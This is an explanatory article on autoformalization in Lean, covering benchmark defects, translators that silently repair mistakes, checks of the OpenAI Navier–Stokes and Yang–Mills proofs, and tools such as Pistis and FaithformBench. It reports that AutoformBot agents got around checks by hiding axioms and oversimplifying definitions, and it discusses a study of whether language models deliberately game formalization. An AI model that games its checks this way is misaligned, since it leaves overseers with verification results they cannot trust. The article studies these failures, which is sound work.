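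The researchers gave an autoformalizer up to 128 attempts at each problem and kept the first translation that compiled and that human experts judged faithful to the English text. A prover then had up to 32 attempts at a proof, and the researchers compared the resulting theorem with the original competition problem. A system can fail because no translation compiles, because the prover finds no proof, or because it proves a theorem that differs from the problem. The last failure is the easiest to overlook because Lean accepts the proof.

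Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for the autoformalizer Herald and 70.8% for Kimina-Prover. If the two stages failed independently, about 69% of the problems would pass both. Ospanov and colleagues report a combined result of 34.8% in their introduction, but 36% in their abstract, where they give 69% for the prover. In their detailed results, Kimina-Prover's closest score to 34.8% is 35.2%, with Kimina's own autoformalizer rather than Herald. The prover Goedel-V2 reached 49.2% with the same autoformalizer. The table shows where attempts with these two provers failed on the 244 test problems.

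| Starting point and scoring | Kimina-Prover | Goedel-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F's own Lean statements | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Kimina translations, every proof counts | 60.2% | 77.5% |
| Kimina translations, no credit for excessively simplified problems | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| The same scoring, corrected benchmark | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| The same scoring, problems restored to competition form | 52.0% | 61.5% |

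Starting from machine translations lowered each prover's score by about 5 points. Giving no credit for excessively simplified problems lowered scores by another 25 to 28 points, so simplification explains most of the drop. Much of it seems to come from the benchmark's own text rather than from the autoformalizer, because scores rose by more than 20 points after Ospanov and colleagues corrected the problems. Newer provers would raise all these scores, but they could not turn a simplified theorem back into the original problem.

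The corrections covered more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been impossible to prove, for reasons such as a missing pair of brackets. Another 88 had been simplified versions of the English problems, and 81 had been excessively simplified, meaning that the goal was significantly different. Goedel-V2 proved 73 of those 81 before correction and 55 after. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, fell from 47 to 17, so part of its earlier score came from statements that were easier than the English problems.

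The 97% for Herald was also too high. It came from an automatic judge that translated each Lean statement back into English and asked a language model whether the result matched the original problem. Experts accepted 66% of Herald's translations overall (62.7% on the test problems and 69.7% on the other half of the benchmark). These figures aren't fully comparable, because the experts read only the first of up to 128 translations that compiled, while the judge may have had more chances to approve one. When each system made a single attempt, the judge was too strict instead, accepting 58.6% of Kimina's test translations while the experts accepted 88.1%.

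### Defects across five benchmarks

miniF2F is not an isolated case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as the 1,518 for a division whose divisor might be zero (Lean defines the result as 0) and the 796 for a subtraction that might stop at zero. In a sample of 55 warnings that the researchers checked by hand, 42 pointed to a real problem.

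The programs could prove a fault in 398 findings. Half of these, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench's files. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite it instead of proving the statement, which is a loophole in the test rather than a mistranslation. Another 79 are counterexamples, which show that the statement is false.

Both totals count findings rather than defective problems. One statement can trigger several findings, and miniF2F appears in seven versions that share most of their problems. FormalMath gives a better idea of the rate. It has 141 proven findings among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its statements have a defect that these programs can prove. That figure leaves out most of the faults in this section, because a program that reads only the Lean code cannot detect that the code omits half of the English question.

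Human experts find far more errors. Chen and colleagues report errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written Lean statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet. Ospanov and colleagues put the share in miniF2F at about 40%. The two miniF2F estimates probably differ because one group treated simplification more strictly than the other.

Expert labels also change with the standard used. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, rechecked 300 statements from Chen and colleagues' data, of which experts had labelled 150 consistent with the English. They applied a single explicit criterion and relabelled 56 of those 150 as inconsistent. No other labels changed.

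Repaired statements can still have faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs to check the two corrected versions of miniF2F and reported eight proven defects in each, three of them counterexamples. This conflicts with Ospanov and colleagues' report that they have a formal proof of every corrected theorem.

False statements lower a prover's score by adding impossible problems, while simplified ones raise it. The two effects may partly cancel, so a plausible overall score does not show that the problems are sound. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 problems with proven defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

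### What a prover's score still shows

These mismatches don't make a score wrong as a count of the Lean statements a model proved, provided that the developer closes loopholes such as axioms and names the exact version of the benchmark. Most comparisons between provers on the same version also remain valid. The five provers that Ospanov and colleagues tested rank in the same order on the original miniF2F and on both corrected versions, although every score falls. Comparing scores from different papers is riskier, because authors often don't say which version they used.

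The reply does not support claims about the English problems. Goedel-V2 proved 82.0% of the original Lean statements, but that is not evidence that it can solve 82% of the competition problems. It scored 49.2% in the end-to-end test. The reply also does not justify copying the label "correct" from a Lean statement to the English text beside it.

Some verdicts carry over even when the formal statement differs from the original. According to Zhao and colleagues, a proof carries over if the formal statement assumes less than the original or concludes more, but not if it assumes more or concludes less. Suppose the original is "if A and H, then G". A proof of "if A, then G" is enough, because it doesn't rely on H. But if the original is "if A, then G and H", the same proof is not enough, because it doesn't establish H.

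By this rule, one of the examples that Ammanamanchi and colleagues list as defective is harmless. It is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension. They call this assumption essential, but the result holds in any dimension, so a proof of the Lean statement also proves the exercise.

The rule is reversed for refutations. Version B of the extreme value theorem assumes less than A, so a proof of B would also have proved A, but the refutation of B does not settle whether A is true. In the multiple-choice problem, proving that the expression never exceeds 112 does not show that 112 is its maximum, but refuting that bound would show that 112 is not the maximum. So when a formal statement drops an assumption, "correct" labels stay reliable and "incorrect" ones become doubtful, and the opposite is true when its goal is easier.

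## Machine-checked proofs and the written arguments behind them

If a formal statement matches the original problem exactly and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true. The written proof may still be invalid, because a language model may have produced the Lean proof using a different argument. Readers can easily take the label "correct" beside a written proof to mean both that the theorem is true and that the written proof is valid.

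### One verdict, two claims

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a short example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The written proof has two steps, factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claiming that both factors are nonnegative for these x. The theorem is true, but both steps are false. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

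Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Such a proof takes only a few lines.

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
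```

The silent correction here is in the proof rather than the statement, so an expert who compared the Lean theorem with the English one would find that they match.

A prover can also replace a sound argument with a different one. Another example is the claim that, for a real symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, so the sum becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of basis and uses symmetry to turn each product in the sum into a square. Both proofs are valid, so the label "valid" would be correct for the written one, even though Lean never checked its change of basis.

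Lean accepts such substitutions. Mao, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) that Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance.

A correct formal proof is slight evidence that the written proof is correct, although Bastounis and colleagues write that it is no evidence at all. Suppose that out of 100 written proofs, 60 are valid, 25 are faulty proofs of true theorems and 15 attempt to prove something false (all invented numbers). If Lean proofs are found for all the true theorems and for nothing else, 60 of the 85 written proofs with a Lean counterpart are valid, or 71%, compared with 60% of the original 100. But those 85 still include all 25 faulty proofs of true theorems. A weaker prover that could only follow the text would have failed on those 25, so its successes would have been better evidence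 about the written proofs. As provers get stronger, their success becomes weaker evidence that the written proof is correct.

Refutations carry over completely. If Lean refutes a faithfully translated theorem, every written proof of it contains an error.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. An internal system found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it in Lean in another 17 hours. OpenAI published a written proof together with the Lean code.

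Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the Lean code does not check the written proof. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error.

One is a lemma about undoing a derivative. F is a smooth function of two periodic variables with average zero, N takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the average-zero function whose derivative in that direction is F. The written lemma bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the closest Lean theorem requires derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

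The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Undoing N can multiply a wave by up to a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 controlled derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves terms of size 1/|k|³. In two dimensions those terms have a finite sum, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof works with terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it needs a fifth.

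A smooth function has derivatives of every order, so the stricter requirement did not prevent the formal proof of the theorem. The calculation above suggests that the written bound is also right, but a reader has to do that calculation because Lean proved only the weaker bound.

In the other place, the argument itself changes. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, the written proof bounds a term involving pressure by a local measure of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The written proof cites a published theorem about certain operators, the Riesz transforms, on the function space L^(3/2). The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the space L² and an inequality that introduces the gradient. If the written proof had misapplied the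 cited theorem, checking the Lean proof would not have revealed the error. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

Two selected examples from a paper of more than 120 pages are not enough to estimate an error rate. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate both with answers from GPT-6 Astra to prompts that already mentioned a suspected mismatch, but they also document each mismatch in detail using the text and the code. OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. That description fits the main theorem well and would mislead only a reader who took it to cover every lemma and the reasoning behind it.

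### Can a translator guarantee the match?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that such mismatches should be expected, and that no system can rule them out in general. They start from the usual procedure, in which a model is given a faithful Lean statement of the theorem and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the draft proves the statement, so a draft can pass even if it repairs an error in the written proof or uses a different argument. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful draft can never pass, so the model can succeed only by departing from the text. This part of the argument is convincing, and the cubic polynomial is an example of it.

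A Lean proof can show that the written argument is valid only if the translation preserves the argument's definitions, claims and steps. Someone who turns the Lean proof back into prose to compare the two texts must still establish that the new prose matches the Lean proof and that its reasoning matches the original.

The last premise is that no program can always produce such a translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if r exists. But if the equation is x + y − n = 0, every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution and r is undefined. For polynomial equations with nine or more unknowns, deciding whether r exists is harder than the halting problem of deciding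 whether a given program ever stops, which no program can solve in every case. A careless translation into Lean hides this difficulty, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so r becomes 1 and Lean accepts the remark.

From this Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem that a finite number of successive limits of computations can solve. The mathematics supports a narrower conclusion, about a translator that must always answer with either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that may reply "unsure", or to one that writes the existence of n as a separate claim for somebody to prove, as a careful reader would ask the textbook's author to do. The result also concerns worst cases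 and does not show how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics.

### Meta's textbook library

Bastounis and colleagues draw practical evidence from AutoformBot, a system from Meta and several partner institutions in which thousands of AI agents translate textbooks into Lean (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, 2026). From 26 open-access books, it produced about 500,000 lines of code and more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations. On its project page, *AutoformBot* (2026), Meta calls the result a "verified library". Of the 4,007 statements the system tried to formalize, 2,855 (71.3%) were counted as successes.

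A statement counted as a success only if it compiled and passed review by three language-model judges. They scored faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality from 0 to 5, and the statement needed at least 3 on each. Under these criteria, the Lean proof had to do genuine mathematical work but didn't have to follow the book's argument. A theorem could also count as a success when its proof used a target lemma that still contained `sorry`, because the system counted the gap only against the lemma.

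Rammal and colleagues report that agents found ways around the checks. Some hid axioms deep in the code. Others oversimplified the definition of a difficult object, such as a manifold, which could spoil many statements built on that definition.

Lean users soon objected in a forum discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Jack McCarthy looked at a book with a reported success rate of 56%, the figure for *Geometry of Manifolds*. He could not find a statement without a fatal error and put the true rate at 0%. Brian Nugent wrote that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results already in Lean's mathematical library. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in the area under discussion.

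These comments cover a few of the harder subjects and are not an audit. If McCarthy is right about all 40 successes in that book, the overall rate falls only from 71.3% to 70.3%. However, the same kind of judge scored every book, so a complete failure on one weakens confidence in the rest. Rammal and colleagues warn against trusting the judges without evidence, but report that experts who inspected one example book broadly agreed with them. In slides from June 2026, Meta (2026) listed among its next steps work with Lean experts on checking faithfulness and preventing cheating.

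One of the three formalizations that Rammal and colleagues print as representative shows how an error in a book can escape. A statistics text bounds the probability that a normally distributed quantity X, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, exceeds its mean by more than t:

P(X − μ > t) ≤ e^(−t²/(2σ²)) / (t√(2π)).

The text's proof first reduces the problem to the standard case σ = 1 and then proves an inequality for that case. The Lean theorem has the same number as the proposition but states only this inequality. The Lean proof is valid, but the proposition as printed is false because of an error in the reduction, which the Lean version omits. Rescaling from σ = 1 to another value introduces a factor of σ, which the printed bound lacks. For σ = 2 and t = 6, the true probability is about 0.00135, while the printed bound is about 0.00074.

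### What the Yang–Mills committee had to check

A committee of five experts did by hand much of what Meta's system had left to models. OpenAI had submitted an AI-written Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which in its pure form describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones, and whether the formalization agreed with the informal treatment.

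On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's test theorem was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The construction did what OpenAI had claimed, but Lean's acceptance of the original test theorem had not been enough to show this.

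The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it depends on, which no proof checker tests for. The statement of 25 November gives no result for the comparison between the formal and informal proofs. Along with the statement, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked each item "unassessed" and listed the problems it already knew of. The label is useful because it lets readers distinguish a machine-checked proof from one whose meaning experts have also checked.

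### Rewriting the prose to suit Lean

Some systems change the written proof before they translate it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, 2025) turn a written proof into a series of formal proof states, each listing what is known at that point and what remains to be shown. Their system then looks for Lean commands that lead from one state to the next. Because the intermediate claims come from the text, the Lean proof should follow the text more closely than one found by unrestricted search.

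But the translated text may differ from the original proof. Before translating, the system removes passages without logical content and replaces words such as "obviously" with explicit steps. If a proof is not rigorous at all, the system generates a new one. When it explores several candidate proofs, it keeps the simplest Lean script that works. For number problems whose variables have a limited range, the prompts include advice to ignore the original proof and check every case.

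Wang and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a competition problem. The task is to show that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 for natural numbers a, m and c that add up to 12. The written proof rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13. The three factors add up to 15, so their product is largest when each is 5, which gives 125 − 13 = 112. The Lean proof limits each number to at most 12 and checks the possible values, at most 13³ = 2,197 combinations. It uses neither the factorization nor the rule about equal factors, so it would still have worked if the written proof had got either of them wrong.

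This design is sensible for Wang and colleagues, who want to prove more theorems with limited computing power, but it creates a problem for labels. Lean's verdict may apply to the rewritten proof, if that proof matches the Lean script, but it does not extend to the original. The system entirely replaces the least rigorous proofs, which most need a negative label. A developer who wants labels for the original texts should keep the verdict with the rewritten version and treat the original as unchecked.

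### Following Euclid sentence by sentence

Mao and colleagues built Pistis, a system that checks the written argument itself, and tested it on the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Proposition 6 of Book I states that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal too. Euclid argues by contradiction. He supposes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece of it equal to the shorter side, and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal a larger one that contains it. A Lean proof can establish the same theorem in one step by laying a mirror image of the triangle over the original. Lean accepts that proof even though it contains none of Euclid's steps.

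Pistis therefore divides the written proof into segments and imposes five conditions on the translation.

| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments, in order, make up the whole written proof | script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes one assertion, with its assumptions identified | expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | Each formal assertion and assumption is faithful to the text | expert |
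| Order | The formal assertions keep the order of the text | script |
| Citation | Every proposition that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before that segment's assertion | script |

A language model first writes a Lean claim for each segment, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and revises the claims until the expert approves them. The system then proves the claims one at a time, breaking difficult ones into smaller lemmas. It is not allowed to change the approved claims. When a claim is hard to prove, the system can try to prove its negation or find a counterexample. Lean checks the finished proof.

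This procedure would turn the false factorization of the cubic polynomial into a separate Lean claim. Setting x = 0 refutes that claim, which would expose the mistake that ChatGPT silently repaired.

Across the three books, Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps. In 33 of them, automatic tools could not derive an assumption the text relied on. Two others are wrong citations in the translated text. In one, the proof of Proposition 1 in Book III cuts a line in half but cites the proposition about halving an angle. Pistis refuted an AI-written proof of another proposition by disproving its claim that a certain angle was a right angle.

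Fourteen researchers and students compared Pistis's proofs of 30 propositions from Book I with those of LeanEuclid, an earlier formalization, without knowing which was which. They rated Pistis higher for following the text's steps, at 4.52 on average against 3.68, and preferred its version overall in 62% of comparisons. In a test on 15 propositions, proving the claims with Pistis cost $15.60 per successful proof, not counting the expert's time. Without Pistis's tools, the same language model finished only six of the 15 within 12 hours, at $28.80 per successful proof.

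Pistis can accept a written proof with missing steps, because Mao and colleagues count a proof as valid if it contains no contradiction. A "proof" of Proposition 6 consisting only of "therefore the sides are equal" could pass, with a gap marked beside it. Pistis also tests each assertion against the theorem's assumptions, so it does not refute a true step that rests on a bad reason. It can flag such a step only as a gap or a citation error. A label based on Pistis should therefore record the gaps as well as the verdict.

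Mao and colleagues say their five conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A script can check the order of the steps, but a person or a language model still has to judge whether a formal claim means what Euclid's sentence means. Euclid's proofs are also short, and Pistis relies on a formal system that logicians designed to model them. Checking a long paper in modern analysis this way would require many more such judgements, about much harder sentences.

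## Translators that repair mistakes before the check

Pistis depends on an expert who approves each formal claim. That is practical for three books of Euclid but not for the huge number of solutions that language models write. Automatic systems therefore use a second language model to translate each step without anyone approving the result, so the translator can correct a mistake unnoticed.

### How Safe checks a step

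*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind. A language model splits a prose solution into steps. For each step, GPT-4o reads the question and the earlier steps, then either marks the step as needing no check or writes a Lean theorem. The theorem's premises are the step's starting points, and its goal is the step's conclusion. If the theorem compiles, a prover tries up to 16 times to prove it.

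In one of their examples, a shirt is on sale for $14.40, which is 60% off the original price. The solution gives the original price as $36, and the translator turns this step into the following theorem.

```lean
theorem test (sale_price original_price : ℝ)
    (h₀ : sale_price = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale_price = 0.4 * original_price) :
    original_price = 36 := by
  sorry
```

The prover finds a proof, so the step passes. But the translator did part of the reasoning when it turned "60% off" into the factor 0.4. Suppose the solution had wrongly used 0.6 and concluded that the original price was $24. If the translator takes 0.4 from the question and 24 from the step, the theorem is false. If it copies 0.6 from the solution, the theorem is true and the step passes, which is correct if the label means only that the step follows from the previous ones. If it uses 0.4 but changes the goal from 24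 to 36, Lean accepts the theorem and the step passes even though its price is wrong.

Safe records one of four outcomes for each step: no check needed, no valid Lean code, proof found, or no proof found. A missing proof is hard to interpret, because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong or the prover may be too weak. Trying to disprove the theorem would help to tell these cases apart, but Safe doesn't do this. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to predict from the whole sequence of outcomes whether the final answer is right, rather than treating each outcome as a label for its step. They combine the network's score with that of a process reward model.

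Using Lean's verdicts this way helped a little. Liu and colleagues had the system choose among five solutions that the open model Llama 3.1 wrote for each of 500 competition problems. It picked a correct answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the best process reward model alone and 50.5% for a majority vote.

The verdict on a single step was much less informative. From another batch of 43,652 steps, GPT-4o produced 30,809 valid Lean theorems, and the prover proved 25,017 of them. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose theorems the prover could not prove. The gap is modest partly because a wrong solution can contain many sound steps. Poor translations probably also contributed, since a language model rated 18.6% of the theorems as poor matches for the original steps.

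### Why translators repair mistakes

The translator's instructions can encourage it to repair mistakes. Liu and colleagues tell GPT-4o that its theorem "should support the step" and that a proof of the theorem should show that the step is correct. The easiest way to write a provable theorem is to write a true one, even if the step is wrong. The instructions don't mention preserving mistakes.

Training can also lead translators to repair mistakes. Developers mostly train specialised translators on correct mathematics, such as textbook theorems and competition problems. For a correct input, "write down what the text claims" and "write down the nearest true theorem" produce the same output, so the examples don't teach the model which rule to follow. Examples that pair a misprinted source with a correct Lean version favour repair. If developers also keep only the statements that a prover can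 prove, they discard every translation that preserves a mistake. Cornish and colleagues likewise suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean, though they did not test this by training a translator differently. They also point out that repair may be useful to someone who wants a provable theorem rather than a verdict on the text.

The Lean compiler can force a translator to repair a student's mistake even when its instructions forbid this. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean rejects the product as meaningless, so the translator cannot write the student's claim as a false theorem. The translator receives the error message and tries again until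 the code compiles, usually by adding the missing transpose. Guo and colleagues found 12 such cases, although they had told the translator to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

A more worrying possibility is that models might deliberately change a problem to get a proof accepted. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested for this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to write their own axioms in Lean and so had many opportunities to cheat. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, but the researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming when a model wrote the statement and the proof together. This suggests that deliberate cheating is not the usual cause of such changes, although the study covered only two general-purpose models on logic problems and did not measure how often translators repair mistakes out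 of habit.

### How FaithformBench measures repair

To measure that, Cornish and colleagues needed pairs of valid and invalid steps. FaithformBench starts from 1,179 error-free solutions in ProcessBench. GPT-5.2 split them into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one relies on. The researchers removed steps that only introduce notation, such as "let x = 5", which left 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 then made an invalid version of each one by introducing a small, plausible change. For example, it changed 2 × 54 = 108 to 2 × 54 = 118.

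Each translator writes a Lean statement for both versions. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then tries to prove the statement and also its negation, with up to two attempts at each. It may prove the statement, refute it or fail to do either. Cornish and colleagues calculate three rates from the results:

- The false negative rate is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refutes. These are cases of error induction.
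- The false positive rate is the share of altered steps whose translation the prover proves. These are silent corrections.
- The failure rate is the share of all inputs, original and altered, for which the translator produces no valid Lean.

Half of the inputs are original steps and half are altered ones, so the share of inputs with a detected failure is

½ × false negative rate + ½ × false positive rate + failure rate.

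This is a lower bound on how often the translator is unfaithful. A weak prover can miss failures but cannot create them, because Lean checks every proof and refutation. The bound also leaves out semantic drift. A low value therefore doesn't show that the translator is faithful.

These results assume that the altered steps are invalid. Three language models judged the changes effective in 97.8% of cases on average. One of the three was GPT-5.2, which had written the changes, so the human check matters. Four people labelled a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, the model had rejected a change that the person accepted. When the researchers removed every altered step that the judges had rejected, no result changed by more than one percentage point.

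### An impossible premise and other routes

One example comes from a second version of the benchmark, in which a script, rather than a language model, alters the steps. In a solution to an olympiad-level problem, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and one step derives 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The script changed 45 to 51. The translator Kimina had correctly made x a real number in the original step, but it translated the altered step as follows.

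```lean
theorem altered_step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) :
    3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  sorry
```

Here x is a natural number, and no natural number satisfies the premise, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The prover therefore derives a contradiction from `h`, and Lean accepts the theorem. If x had remained real, the prover could have refuted the statement with x = log₃ 5, which satisfies the premise and gives 45. The theorem still contains the wrong number 51, so a reader who compared only the formulas would find no discrepancy.

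Other translations became provable in different ways.

| Translator | Altered step | Lean statement | Why Lean accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The number is now right |
| GPT-5.2 | A line segment has length 12 (the true length is 13) | 12 = 12 | The segment is gone |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation for natural numbers n | Division of natural numbers rounds down, so both sides are 0 |
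| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | If that equation holds, then it holds | The goal is also a premise |

Cornish and colleagues count all of these as silent corrections. Only StepFun corrected the mistake in the ordinary sense. The other translations lost the claim or made it trivial, so a preference for correct mathematics explains them less well. The false positive rate combines both kinds of failure, which affect labels in the same way.

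The Claude example is debatable. The original step, "change = amount paid − total cost", defines "change". Without a premise that defines the term, even the original step, translated literally, would mean that the equation holds for any three numbers, which is false. A translator therefore couldn't preserve both verdicts by copying the text, and the step arguably belonged with the definitions that the researchers removed.

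### Why the best specialised translator repaired the most

The researchers tested four specialised translators with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald) and four much larger general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus). The specialised translators introduced errors relatively rarely. In one case, Herald translated a claim about the three roots of a particular cubic equation. It kept the condition that their product is 1 but left out the condition that the numbers are roots, and the prover refuted the translation with 1, −1 and −1.

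Silent correction was common in all four translators. Goedel had the highest false positive rate on the three harder problem sets, which range from competition to olympiad level. But it also had the best overall score, followed by StepFun, with Kimina and Herald further behind. Goedel had the lowest false negative rate, and it was the only specialised translator that produced valid Lean for more than 90% of inputs on each of the harder sets.

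The formula shows how both can be true. A translator can fail to produce valid Lean on any input, but it can silently correct a step only in the altered half. A translator that corrected every altered step and made no other mistake would score 50%, the same as one that produced no Lean for half of its inputs. The next example compares two translators with invented rates.

| | Failure rate | False negative rate | False positive rate | Lower bound on unfaithfulness |
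|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator A | 5% | 2% | 40% | 26% |
| Translator B | 30% | 4% | 25% | 44.5% |

Translator A scores higher, although it passes more faulty steps. A developer who wants to catch mistakes might prefer B, because a step without valid Lean gets no label rather than a wrong one.

B's false positive rate is also lower partly because B fails more often, and a translator cannot correct a step it fails to translate. If each translator fails as often on altered steps as on original ones, A has 40 silent corrections among 95 translations of altered steps (42%) and B has 25 among 70 (36%). The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6. Cornish and colleagues conclude that the specialised translators best at preserving valid steps are also the most prone to correct invalid ones. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it covers just four systems and failures lower the false positive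 rates of the weaker ones.

The general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections than the specialised translators and generally failed less often too. Reducing silent corrections therefore doesn't have to mean more failures, and failures can't explain these models' lower false positive rates. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better overall scores than Goedel on all four problem sets. However, the researchers told the general-purpose models never to correct a mistake and showed them examples of false statements copied faithfully into Lean. They describe no such instruction for the specialised translators, so the study can't separate the effects of size, training and instructions.

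Goedel seems to repair crude mistakes more often than subtle ones. The scripted alterations are cruder than those written by GPT-5.2, and often just change the last number in a step. On the three harder sets, the share of altered steps that became provable rose by 9 to 11 points for Goedel and by at most 5 for any other specialised translator. Cornish and colleagues suggest that Goedel recognises and corrects such mistakes more easily. The script also sometimes leaves a step true, as when it changes "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", but this would have affected all four translators. If a translator mostly repairs the mistakes it recognises, the check is least reliable for errors that should be easiest to catch.

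### Students' proofs in LeanSide

FaithformBench tests translators on their own, using artificial mistakes. Guo and colleagues tested a complete system, LeanSide, on 137 proofs that 23 students wrote in study sessions. Experts found 56 proofs fully correct, 57 with at least one wrong step, and 24 correct as far as they went but incomplete. LeanSide passed very few of the faulty or incomplete proofs, but it wrongly marked 11 of the 56 correct ones as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

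The translator was still far less faithful to incorrect steps than to correct ones. It changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). The 12 repairs that the compiler forced are part of this problem. In other cases, the translator turned a student's vague step into a stronger claim than the student had intended.

Even so, few faulty proofs passed, probably because they contained about two wrong steps on average and LeanSide had to miss all of them. It also helps that LeanSide, like Pistis, writes a separate statement for each claim before the prover starts. Each statement may assume only the problem's conditions and what the student has declared, so an earlier false claim cannot serve as a premise for a later one.

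Most of the wrongly rejected steps had accurate translations. LeanSide rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. Since a proof had about eight steps on average, even this low rate affects a sizeable share of proofs. LeanSide uses a fast prover with a library of ready-made lemmas for the expected solutions, so it often fails on an unusual approach. It also has trouble when students don't say what their symbols stand for. If a student writes P = UΣV without saying that these are matrices, the translator may treat them as numbers.

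LeanSide also shows students what it has checked. A language model translates each Lean statement back into prose without seeing the student's text, and the student can compare the two. Students recognised 83% of the translations that experts considered unfaithful. In 11 of 87 revisions, they found their own mistake because LeanSide's version of the step was right and theirs wasn't. When students overlooked a changed step, LeanSide had usually marked it as verified and they were busy with steps that had error messages. One student learned only from the comments in the Lean code that a verified step was trivially true because both sides reduced to 0.

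### Filtering the evidence in FaithSieve

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of the reader to compare the two versions. Its goal is to find the first error in a proof, so it must not rewrite weak proofs the way the chain-of-states translator does.

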